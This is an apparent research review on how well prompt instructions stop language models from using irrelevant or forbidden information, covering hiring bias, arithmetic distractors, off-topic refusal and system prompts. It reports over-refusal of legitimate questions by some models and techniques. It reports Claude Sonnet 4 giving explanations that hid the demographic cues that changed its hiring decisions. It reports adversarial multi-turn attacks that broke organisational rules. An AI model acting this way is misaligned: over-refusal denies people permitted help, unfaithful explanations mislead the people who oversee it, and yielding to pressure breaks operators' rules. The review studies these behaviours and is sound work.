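Telling Claude that citrus fruit was irrelevant weakened the concept in its activations, but the fruit could never have changed the answer in that experiment. Most people who write such an instruction are referring to material that could change the answer. For example, a student who pastes in a text and says that the second chapter doesn't matter wants the answer the model would have given without that chapter.

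What matters here is how far the unwanted information influences the answer. Suppose that a model gets a share $a$ of problems right, and that an irrelevant sentence lowers this share. The fraction of the damage that an instruction repairs is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{instruction}} - a_{\text{bare mention}}}{a_{\text{no mention}} - a_{\text{bare mention}}}$$

If $R$ is 0, the instruction made no difference, and if it is 1, the irrelevant sentence no longer does any harm. If $R$ is negative, the instruction increased the harm, which would be a strong white-bear effect in behaviour.

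### Race, gender and age in decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, nearly made a direct comparison between an irrelevance statement and a prohibition. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether a firm should offer an applicant a job. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 was to answer "yes".

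Their discrimination score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{group}}$ is the probability of "yes" for the group and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that for the reference man. If his probability is 50%, a score of 1 means the group's is 73%. With no added instruction, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to people over 60.

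Tamkin and colleagues added various statements to the end of the question. In one, "Ignore demographics", they told the model that the full profile was there "due to a technical quirk in our system" and that "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". They asked it to imagine a profile without them. In another, "Illegal to discriminate", they wrote that it was "really really important" that demographic characteristics "do not influence this decision", and warned that discrimination in either direction "will cause negative legal ramifications for us".

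The two instructions reduced the influence of demographics about equally well, but neither quite removed it. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%, and the decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The remaining influence may be larger than this average, because a negative score for age would partly cancel the positive scores for race and gender.

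This tie is hard to interpret because the two wordings overlap. The "ignore" statement says that using the information is illegal, and the "illegal" statement says that the information shouldn't affect the decision, which is close to calling it irrelevant. The "ignore" statement also gives an innocent reason for mentioning the information. That reason should help if models treat everything in a prompt as meant to be used, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the legal warning.

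It would also have been useful to give Claude 2 the redacted profile it was told to imagine in the "ignore" statement. Even if two groups are treated equally, both might get different decisions than they would have without the demographic details.

### When the hiring prompt becomes more realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions like these still work in a more detailed prompt. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked seven models whether to interview the applicant. The simple version of the prompt contains little besides the résumé and the instruction. The realistic version adds the job's location and a description of Meta's culture from its careers pages.

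Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose to interview the Black applicant than the white applicant with the same résumé. The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven models.

| What the instruction tells the model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Range across models, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
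| "Remember, it's illegal to discriminate against applicants" | 0.1 | 7.7 | 1.3 to 14.4 |
| The "illegal" statement from Tamkin and colleagues, lightly adapted | 0.9 | 6.4 | 1.8 to 10.8 |
| "Always double-check your assessment for hidden assumptions" | 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.4 to 14.9 |
| A long statement about judging skills, experience and potential | 1.1 | 8.5 | 2.8 to 13.0 |

With every instruction, the gap was small in the simple prompt and much larger in the realistic one. No wording was consistently best. In Mistral Small 24B, the statement from Tamkin and colleagues left a gap of only 4.1 points, while the other three left gaps of 13 to 15 points. But in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its gap was twice as large as the one left by the advice about hidden assumptions. The longest instruction had the largest average gap, even though it specifically warns that a language model might favour one group with good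 intentions.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that anti-bias prompts fail in realistic settings. Their experiment shows that the prompts don't remove the bias, but not whether they reduce it, because every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. Without one, the gap in the realistic prompt might have been larger or smaller. The gap they found could therefore come from an instruction that was too weak or from one that backfired by drawing attention to race.

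There is some reason to doubt that the instructions caused the bias. Claude 2 favoured the same groups in 2023 without any such instruction in its prompt, and the gap nearly vanished in the simple prompt, which had the same instructions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity might interact with the instructions, but removing that language left the gap about the same size. This evidence isn't conclusive, and an easy way to settle the question would be to run the realistic prompt without any instruction.

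They didn't test the "ignore" wording either, so their study can't show whether an irrelevance statement would have coped better with the added detail.

The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It cited an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies among its reasons for the rejection. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and the model never mentioned race or gender as a factor in its reasoning. Information that a prompt tells a model to disregard can therefore affect a decision without appearing in the model's explanation.

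### Editing the activations instead

Karvonen and Marks compared the instructions with a direct edit to the activations of the four open models. For race and for gender, they used the questions from Tamkin and colleagues to find a direction that separates the two groups. They then set the activations' component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Minder and colleagues used the same kind of edit to switch a model between its context and its memory, but Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer and token.

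With the edit, the racial gap averaged over the four instructions was typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The prompts also contained the instructions, so these results reflect the edit and the instructions combined. Removing the information still worked much better than only telling the models not to use it.

The edit can have side effects. In the realistic prompt, Gemma 3 12B selected about 48% of the white applicants and 59% of the Black applicants for interviews before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards. This closed the gap but raised the overall interview rate. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell by 3.7 points. The other three models lost about 1 point or less.

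Leaving the names out of the prompt wouldn't have been enough, because a prompt that never mentions a topic can still contain enough clues for it to influence the answer. Karvonen and Marks also used anonymous résumés that mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. The models chose applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, more often than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap reached 13 points in one case, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too.

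It isn't clear whether newer models follow these instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were under 2 points with the simple prompt but 7 to 11 points with the realistic one. The 2023 study used a different measure and different questions, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure how much Claude improved.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Arithmetic problems are useful here because adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the right answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one such sentence to each of 100 school problems that at least one of their methods could solve. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence says her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. One method then calculated the cost of the soap as if Maria bought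 it every ten months.

The researchers made about 58,000 versions by varying the sentence and tested 4,000 of them on two OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They then added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" at the start of the prompt. The last column of the table gives $R$, the share of the lost accuracy that the instruction restored.

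| Model and method | Original problems | With the irrelevant sentence | With the instruction too | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, step by step after one worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 24% |
| code-davinci-002, step by step with no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 10% |
| code-davinci-002, splitting the problem into parts | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 19% |
| code-davinci-002, writing a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 8% |
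| text-davinci-003, step by step after one worked example | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% | 25% |
| text-davinci-003, splitting the problem into parts | 81.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 9% |

The instruction helped in every row but never restored more than a quarter of the lost accuracy. A stricter measure counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right no matter which irrelevant sentence the researchers add. By this measure, the instruction raised the number of solved problems from 6 to 15 out of 100 for the method in the first row.

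The gain seems to come from the words about irrelevance, not just from a general improvement in arithmetic. The instruction "Solve grade school math problems" alone made no significant difference, and the full instruction didn't raise accuracy much on problems that had no irrelevant sentence added.

Other methods did about as well or better. A worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised accuracy in the first row from 72.4% to 76.8%, almost as much as the instruction did. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 88.1%.

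Shi and colleagues also tried the instruction on questions about football reports, which naturally contain a lot of information that a given question doesn't need. The gains were 1 to 2.6 percentage points.

Unlike "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task", this instruction doesn't name what to ignore, so it avoids priming the unwanted topic. But the model then has to identify the irrelevant information itself. If it still uses the detail about the neighbour's shampoo, it may not have identified that detail as irrelevant, or it may have done so and failed to ignore it. Sentences on the same topic as the problem, which are also the hardest to identify as irrelevant, reduced accuracy the most. For the method in the first row, accuracy was 63% with these sentences and 81% with sentences on other topics.

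### Reasoning models and distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason before they answer kept high accuracy on the 2023 problems however long they reasoned. So they devised easier questions with more distracting text around them. One question is how many animals you have if you have a cat and a dog, with irrelevant probabilities about the animals' weights added to the prompt.

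Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning before it went back to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, although it tended to reason for less time.

When Gema and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's reasoning budget, its accuracy on questions with five distracting sentences stayed about the same as the budget changed. Its accuracy did fall from 70% to 30% between shorter and longer answers to the same question when R1 chose how long to reason, seemingly the largest drop of any model tested. But the extra length needn't have caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may reason for longer.

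In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic distractions on 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and alignment. They added a random document, an unrelated conversation or a "hard negative" (a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 48.0 with a hard negative.

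The largest reported fall, about 80%, is for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. This is partly due to the use of the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. The model's score on one tool-use test dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average over the 11 tests would still show a large fall, about 45%.

Lee and colleagues then tried to make three open models more robust by changing the prompt. They used a format designed to help a model find and reason over relevant passages in a large collection, which isn't the same as telling it to ignore something. Of nine combinations of model and distraction, five improved and four got worse, mostly by small amounts. The biggest apparent gain, from 6.3 to 14.4, again came mostly from a rise from 0.8 to 3.5 on one tool-use test.

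Training worked better than changing the prompt. The researchers rewarded models both for correct answers and for copying or paraphrasing the useful information before answering. With hard negatives, this raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 33.4, while changing the prompt raised it only to 25.0. The reward does not require the model to name the information it should leave out. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also made models more robust to irrelevant context by training them on problems with strong distractors, and the benefit extended to kinds of problems that were not in the training set.

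Newer models do better on some tests without any special training of this kind. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow a four-step chain of deduction among up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B made no errors with all 128, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. But the rules in this test are artificial and may be easy to tell apart. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that irrelevant details in Bangla maths problems still lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 percentage points, and that these models used about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones.

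Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information can't help much when the model already ignores it. Where distraction still causes errors, the 2023 results suggest that such an instruction would help somewhat. However, Gema and colleagues didn't include one in their main experiments, and the prompt format that Lee and colleagues tried is only a rough substitute.

### Arbitrary numbers and outdated facts

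People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Psychologists call this anchoring. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will probably guess a greater length than someone asked whether it is longer than 500. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that anchors also affect language models. The probabilities that six open models gave to different answers mostly moved towards the anchor, by amounts that varied widely between models.

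*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares several ways of reducing anchoring, none of which eliminated it. Having the model reason before answering worked best. The paper also suggests adding balanced information to the prompt to draw the model away from the anchor. That suggestion resembles the advice to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do.

Reasoning helps with anchors, while longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 more distractible, possibly because an anchor biases a quick guess, which reasoning can replace with a better estimate. A simple counting question needs no reasoning, so extra reasoning mainly gives the model more opportunities to use the irrelevant numbers.

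*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence here protects the answer from an irrelevant number, whereas a strong expectation made Qwen2.5 more likely to use a prohibited word. Telling a model that the number is arbitrary should therefore matter most when the model has little idea of the answer.

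Outdated facts are a harder case, because they were once the right answer. Suppose a log records a parcel in Leeds, then York, then Hull, and someone asks where it is now. The question implies that the first two entries no longer matter. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes similar tests, in which a prompt repeatedly updates the values of several items and ends with a question about the latest ones. Models often answered with an outdated value. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers shifted from recent values to much older ones, and eventually to values that had never been correct for that item.

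*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that, in all 39 models tested, earlier information interfered with recall of later information more than the other way round. The difference was large (*d* = 1.73), and psychologists usually find the opposite when people learn pairs of words. In these models, a correction later in the prompt is at a disadvantage against the original information.

These results show that asking for the current value doesn't reliably make a model disregard the old ones, so an explicit instruction such as "disregard the earlier figures" would have to overcome a strong tendency. They don't show that such an instruction is useless. Testing its effect requires comparing three prompts: one with the old values and no instruction, one with the old values and the instruction, and one without the old values.

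### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares a bare mention, a prohibition and an irrelevance statement on the same behavioural task. The main studies of instructions each leave out a different part of the comparison:

| Study | No mention | Mention without an instruction | Prohibition | Irrelevance or "ignore" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but combined with a prohibition |
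| Karvonen and Marks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but without naming what to ignore |

A problem that Shi and colleagues used as a worked example would be a good starting point. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. How many apples do they have together? The answer is 12, and a model that counts the peaches would say 16. The versions to compare could be:

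| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| No mention | The problem leaves Liz out |
| Bare mention | Add "Liz's peaches are ripe." |
| Prohibition | Add "Do not use the number of peaches." |
| Irrelevance statement | Add "The number of peaches is irrelevant to this question." |
| General instruction | Add "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information." |

All but the first keep the sentence about Liz's 4 peaches. The bare mention needs an extra sentence that repeats the word "peaches", because the prohibition and the irrelevance statement both repeat it. Without that sentence, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of another mention.

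The problems would have to be hard enough for the irrelevant sentence to cause errors in the model being tested. Otherwise the denominator of $R$ would be close to zero and $R$ would mean little. To detect a 5-percentage-point difference between two wordings when accuracy is around 75%, a study would need roughly 1,200 problems for each wording, or fewer if every problem appeared in every version. This is well within the size of the 2023 experiment.

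A second set of prompts should include false statements that a fact is irrelevant, such as "The number of apples Anna has is irrelevant" when the answer depends on that number. This would test whether a model treats the statement as an order or as information to weigh against the rest of the prompt. A model that follows it as an order would get the answer wrong, while one that judges relevance from the whole prompt would still use the number.

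The same design would work for hiring, using a résumé with race redacted as the version that doesn't mention it. Researchers could also run it on an open model, record the activations, and check whether the wording that most weakens race in the activations is the one that weakens its influence on the decision.

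## How far a prompt can be relied on to keep a topic out

Developers have to write prompts before anyone has properly compared different wordings. A shop that doesn't want its assistant to discuss a competitor can put an instruction in the system prompt, train the model to avoid the subject, or have other software check each reply before the customer sees it. The instruction is by far the easiest option, but people disagree about whether it is reliable enough on its own.

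### The case for using a prompt

A prompt takes little effort to write, works immediately and is easy to change. It can also be used on models whose weights the developer can't see or alter, which include most of the strongest ones. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. This requires data and computing time, and can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

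Capable models also obey such prompts most of the time. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant may and may not do, supplied a standard reply for anything else and gave examples. They then asked each assistant 50 questions within its job and more than 3,000 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

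| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

The first three models refused nearly everything off-topic while still answering legitimate questions. Mistral 24B and GPT-4o mini also refused nearly everything off-topic, but they refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions too. All the models received the same prompts, so the choice of model greatly affected how many legitimate questions were refused.

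The test is easier than real use in one respect, because a multiple-choice exam question is obviously out of place in a conversation with a bank. Some models did worse when the researchers disguised off-topic questions as on-topic ones. GPT-5 refused 63% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as before.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Across seven sizes of Qwen3, the average refusal rate for plain off-topic questions was 70% without reasoning and 50% with it, although two of the seven did much better with it. But in the Taboo experiment, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B much better at following instructions. This may be because checking a draft for five forbidden words is a more clearly defined task than judging whether a question falls within the model's assigned job.

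### Forbidding a topic and everything under it

Someone who forbids a topic usually wants to exclude its subtopics as well. A model that mustn't discuss rivers shouldn't discuss the Nile, but it should still answer questions about oceans. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested this with 394 concepts arranged in a hierarchy, all harmless so that the models' existing safety training wouldn't affect the results.

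They compared five techniques. The first was a plain instruction to abstain from the concept, and the second added six worked examples with reasoning. The third, activation steering, detected questions about the concept from the model's activations and then added a vector that makes the model refuse. The fourth was fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary answers, and the fifth followed this with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The table averages results over the models each technique ran on, six for the two prompting techniques and four for the others.

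| Technique | Refused questions on the concept | Refused questions on its sub-concepts | Answered questions on neighbouring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| Instruction with examples | 94% | 73% | 75% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% |

An instruction with examples was the best way to make a model refuse questions about the concept itself. Results for the plain instruction varied widely between models. Four refused at least 90% of the time, but Gemma 2 2B refused 25% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 37%.

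On sub-concepts, the refusal rate fell by 21 to 26 percentage points with prompting and steering, but by only 7 with fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that at most 35% of the failures occurred because the model didn't know that the sub-concept belonged to the concept.

But fine-tuning had an advantage because of the content of its training data, which included 20 questions about sub-concepts, while the plain instruction only named the concept. A prompt that listed the main sub-topics might close part of the gap, though it would have to mention each of them. The study didn't test such a prompt.

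Vasisht and colleagues also write that prompting and steering lead to over-refusal. They base this on the gap in each model between the share of sub-concept questions it refused and the share of neighbouring questions it answered. This gap averaged 26 to 47 points for prompting and steering and 10 for fine-tuning. It looks smaller in the table because it ran in opposite directions in different models. However, a technique can also have a wide gap because it refuses too few sub-concept questions while answering nearly all the neighbouring ones. In their results, fine-tuning refused the most neighbouring questions, at 31%, compared with 14 to 25% for prompting and steering. It refused about half of the neighbouring questions for combined concepts, such as damage to rivers from nylon production.

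The study counts refusals, which it detects from phrases such as "I cannot". Declining a question about rivers is a different task from describing Egypt without mentioning the Nile, so these rates don't show how well any of the techniques would keep a topic out of an answer.

### Naming only what is allowed

A developer can avoid naming the unwanted topics by describing the permitted ones instead. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, used the system prompt "You are an assistant who only answers requests related to Sentiment Analysis", followed by a fixed reply for the model to give to all other requests. Sentiment analysis means judging whether a text is positive or negative. In another experiment, they gave Mistral-7B a wider job, either several classification and writing tasks or mathematics and programming.

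The researchers compared the prompt alone with methods that added training to it. Fine-tuning and preference training were similar to those in the previous study. A probe classified each request from the model's activations before the model answered. A method called circuit breakers trained the model to move its activations on unwanted requests away from their usual direction, which disrupts the answer, while keeping those on permitted requests the same. In each table cell, the first figure is for classification and writing, and the second for mathematics and programming.

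| Method | Refused outside requests like those in training | Refused other outside requests | Wrongly refused permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70%, 33% | 42%, 28% | 10%, 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 95%, 99% | 28%, 52% | 1%, 0% |
| Preference training | 100%, 100% | 54%, 78% | 1%, 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100%, 100% | 79%, 96% | 10%, 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 100%, 100% | 54%, 64% | 7%, 26% |
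| Probe | 100%, 100% | 91%, 93% | 19%, 4% |

With the prompt alone, the model refused between 28% and 70% of the requests it should have refused. None of the failures can be due to priming, because the prompt never named the forbidden topics. The model answered what people asked. Its results with the prompt also varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 33%.

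Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request in its training data but poorly on new ones. In the classification and writing setting, the model refused fewer of the new kinds after fine-tuning than with the prompt alone. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better when the training examples of unwanted requests were more varied. They recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe, because circuit breakers are hard to tune.

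These are small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher in *OffTopicEval*, which suggests that prompts have become more reliable since. That study's prompts were also far more detailed, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

### Over a long conversation

Most of these tests ask a single question, but a customer may send dozens of messages. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 conversations in which the user's rules changed. The model followed 89% of the current rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. It still followed withdrawn rules on 11% of the turns after a change.

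Having the model write out the current rules before each answer reduced the share of rules it obeyed by 21 percentage points. Its list was correct only 0.3% of the time. A larger model might keep a better list, but developers can't assume that this step helps.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took the rules in *SEQUOR* from real conversations and also found that models followed them less as simulated conversations went on. With several rules at once, accuracy fell by more than 40%.

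Instructions are usually said to weaken because the model pays less attention to them as more text follows. *DIAL* (2026) gives this explanation in presenting a steering method that acts on every token the model writes. But the method also weakened, scoring lower on turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked separately, even though the steering never got further from the text being written. So the earlier turns probably interfere in some other way as well, perhaps because the model continues in the style of its previous replies.

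Both kinds of decline apply to rules in general, not only prohibitions. Judging by Gamage's results, a prohibition on something the model rarely writes is likely to last longer than one on something it writes habitually.

One remedy is to repeat the instruction, as Anthropic does. Its *System prompts* page, which lists the instructions behind its consumer apps, includes prompts for two models from 2025 that contain the sentence "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic's software can add a reminder to the end of the user's message, and it still does this for Claude Opus 5.

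Lei and colleagues tested a reminder on single questions by adding "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" after the user's message, along with a request to respond appropriately. The reminder raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 70% to 98%, and the model still answered almost as many on-topic questions as before. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 98.4% to 99.3%.

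But the share of on-topic questions answered fell from 74% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B and from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The wording may be the cause. "The above text" includes the customer's question, so a model that took the sentence literally would have nothing left to answer. A reminder that only repeated the rule might avoid this.

### When the user wants something else

The length of a conversation matters less than what the user is trying to do. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) gave models rules like those an organisation might set for its own assistant, then measured how often the models clearly broke one. It compared a single message, an ordinary conversation, and a conversation with a program that kept trying to get the model to break the rule.

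| Model | Single message | Ordinary conversation | Determined opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84% |

The paper concludes that models are consistently more prone to violations over several turns. Its figures support this for conversations with the determined opponent, but in ordinary conversations the violation rate rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, whose obedience also declined in *StateWise*.

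The last column also overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, because the opponent had five attempts at each rule and needed only one success. If the attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25% would mean that each attempt succeeded about 5.6% of the time.

Users can wear a model down without trying to get around its prompt. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models often adopt the user's view under sustained pressure. A customer who asks four times whether the rival's kettle is better may be applying that pressure only because they want an answer.

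### From one answer to twenty

Even a low failure rate adds up over many answers. When semantic pressure was low, so that Qwen2.5-7B was unlikely to use the forbidden word anyway, Rana found that it still did so in about 5.4% of its answers. If every answer has this chance of failing and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 20 answers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.054)^{20} \approx 1 - 0.33 = 0.67$$

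An assistant that follows its rule in almost 95% of answers would break it at least once in about two thirds of 20-answer conversations.

Independence means that knowing whether one answer failed tells us nothing about the others. This is unlikely in a real conversation. Some questions invite the forbidden topic much more than others, and people tend to stay on one subject. Suppose that half of all conversations have a failure rate of 10.8% per answer and the other half never fail. The average is still 5.4%, but the share of conversations with at least one failure is now

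$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.892^{20}\right) \approx 0.45$$

The failures are just as numerous overall, but they are concentrated in fewer conversations.

If the model follows the instruction less reliably as the conversation goes on, the risk is higher than in the simple calculation. If the failure rate starts at 5.4% and rises by half a percentage point with each answer, the chance of at least one failure in 20 answers is about 88%.

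One failure can also make later ones more likely. Lei and colleagues let an assistant for human resources answer a disguised off-topic question and then asked it plain ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 53% of the plain questions, compared with 99.6% when they came at the start of a conversation. Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 88% to 59% and Qwen3 30B's from 99.9% to 81%, while Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 24B stayed at about 99%.

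So 67% is best treated as a rough guide. More generally, a rate measured on single answers is weak evidence about whole conversations, which developers should measure directly.

### What AI companies write in their own prompts

Companies that train models often have to name a topic they want to keep out of most replies. Anthropic's prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 give the winner and loser of the 2024 US presidential election, then add, "Claude does not mention this information unless it is relevant to the user's query". Leaving the election out wasn't a good option, presumably because the models' training data ended soon afterwards and might not cover the result reliably.

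Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian page for a newer model's prompt, uses the same form for the date when the model's reliable knowledge ends: Claude "only mentions the cutoff when relevant".

This wording prohibits a topic "unless it is relevant", so the model has to judge relevance each time. The statements used in the experiments, such as "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task", settled that in advance. The exception suits a company that can't foresee what people will ask, but it also means the model has to keep considering the topic. None of the experiments on activations used a conditional wording, so we don't know how strongly the model represents the concept when given one.

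OpenAI used a similar sentence to discourage its model from mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Two thirds of the mentions came from a playful personality setting called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of all responses. Mentions of goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

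The cause was a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but which also favoured creature words. The habit then spread to responses without that setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI's account doesn't quote the instruction, but the company published it with the Codex software, where Gizmodo (*'Never Talk About Goblins'*) and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it. The instruction bans talk of six named creatures, including goblins and pigeons, and of all other animals, unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

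OpenAI plainly expected the instruction naming goblins to reduce mentions of them, but it gives no figures for how often they appeared with and without the instruction. Anyone could measure this by running the same tasks both ways, since OpenAI's account includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction. This would be an easy and unusually realistic test of a prohibition. OpenAI treats the instruction as a stopgap and the change in training as the real fix.

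Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how a prompt can specify what to do instead. When someone asks for a picture of a protected character, the prompt instructs Claude to name the character once, decline, and offer an alternative, without listing the features it is leaving out. In the example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog and gets a skateboarding axolotl.

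This replaces one named creature with another, and Willison wondered whether the model would now be slightly more likely to mention axolotls. It's a fair question, given how readily models copy examples, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### Writing such a prompt

The evidence supports five steps, though researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Step | What experiments show | What is still an inference |
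|---|---|---|
| Leave the topic out if it wouldn't come up anyway | A concept that the prompt doesn't name is almost absent from the activations | That omission makes an unwanted mention less likely in ordinary replies |
| Call it irrelevant if the prompt has to name it | This weakened the concept in Claude, but worked no better than "don't think" in open models | That it keeps a named topic out of replies |
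| Say what to do instead | Developers recommend it without published comparisons | The whole benefit |
| Test replies under pressure | Rules that hold in ordinary conversations often fail against a determined user | That a prompt which passes will hold in real use |
| Filter replies where a failure is costly | Blocking forbidden words as the model writes works well | That filters work as well for whole topics |

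The first step, leaving the topic out of the prompt, won't work if the topic is a natural part of the answer, as the forbidden words were in the Taboo experiment. In that case, a plain prohibition is the best-tested instruction. Omission makes most sense for topics that only the prompt would raise, and for confidential information that the model doesn't need. The models that revealed protected records despite a rule against it couldn't have done so if they hadn't been given the records.

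An irrelevance statement should also be true, so it doesn't suit a topic that customers are likely to ask about. For such a topic, an instruction that tells the model what to say instead is clearer. For example, the shop could write, "If a customer asks about another company's products, describe the closest product we sell." This mentions competitors only in general terms.

Tests should use the full prompt, because an instruction can work in a short prompt and fail in a longer one, as the anti-bias instructions did in hiring. They should also include whole conversations and users who persist. The chance of any failure in 20 independent answers is below 5% only if the failure rate per answer is below about 0.26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 1,170 test answers without a failure.

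A separate filter is worth adding if one failure would be serious. Candussio and colleagues tried two ways of blocking the forbidden words while the model wrote. One set the probability of all related tokens to zero in advance. The other checked each finished word and went back to replace it if it was forbidden. Gemma's descriptions then followed the rules in 98.5% and 96.4% of cases, compared with 91.2% for the prompt. In nearly all the remaining failures, the model gave away the word it was supposed to describe, which the filter didn't block.

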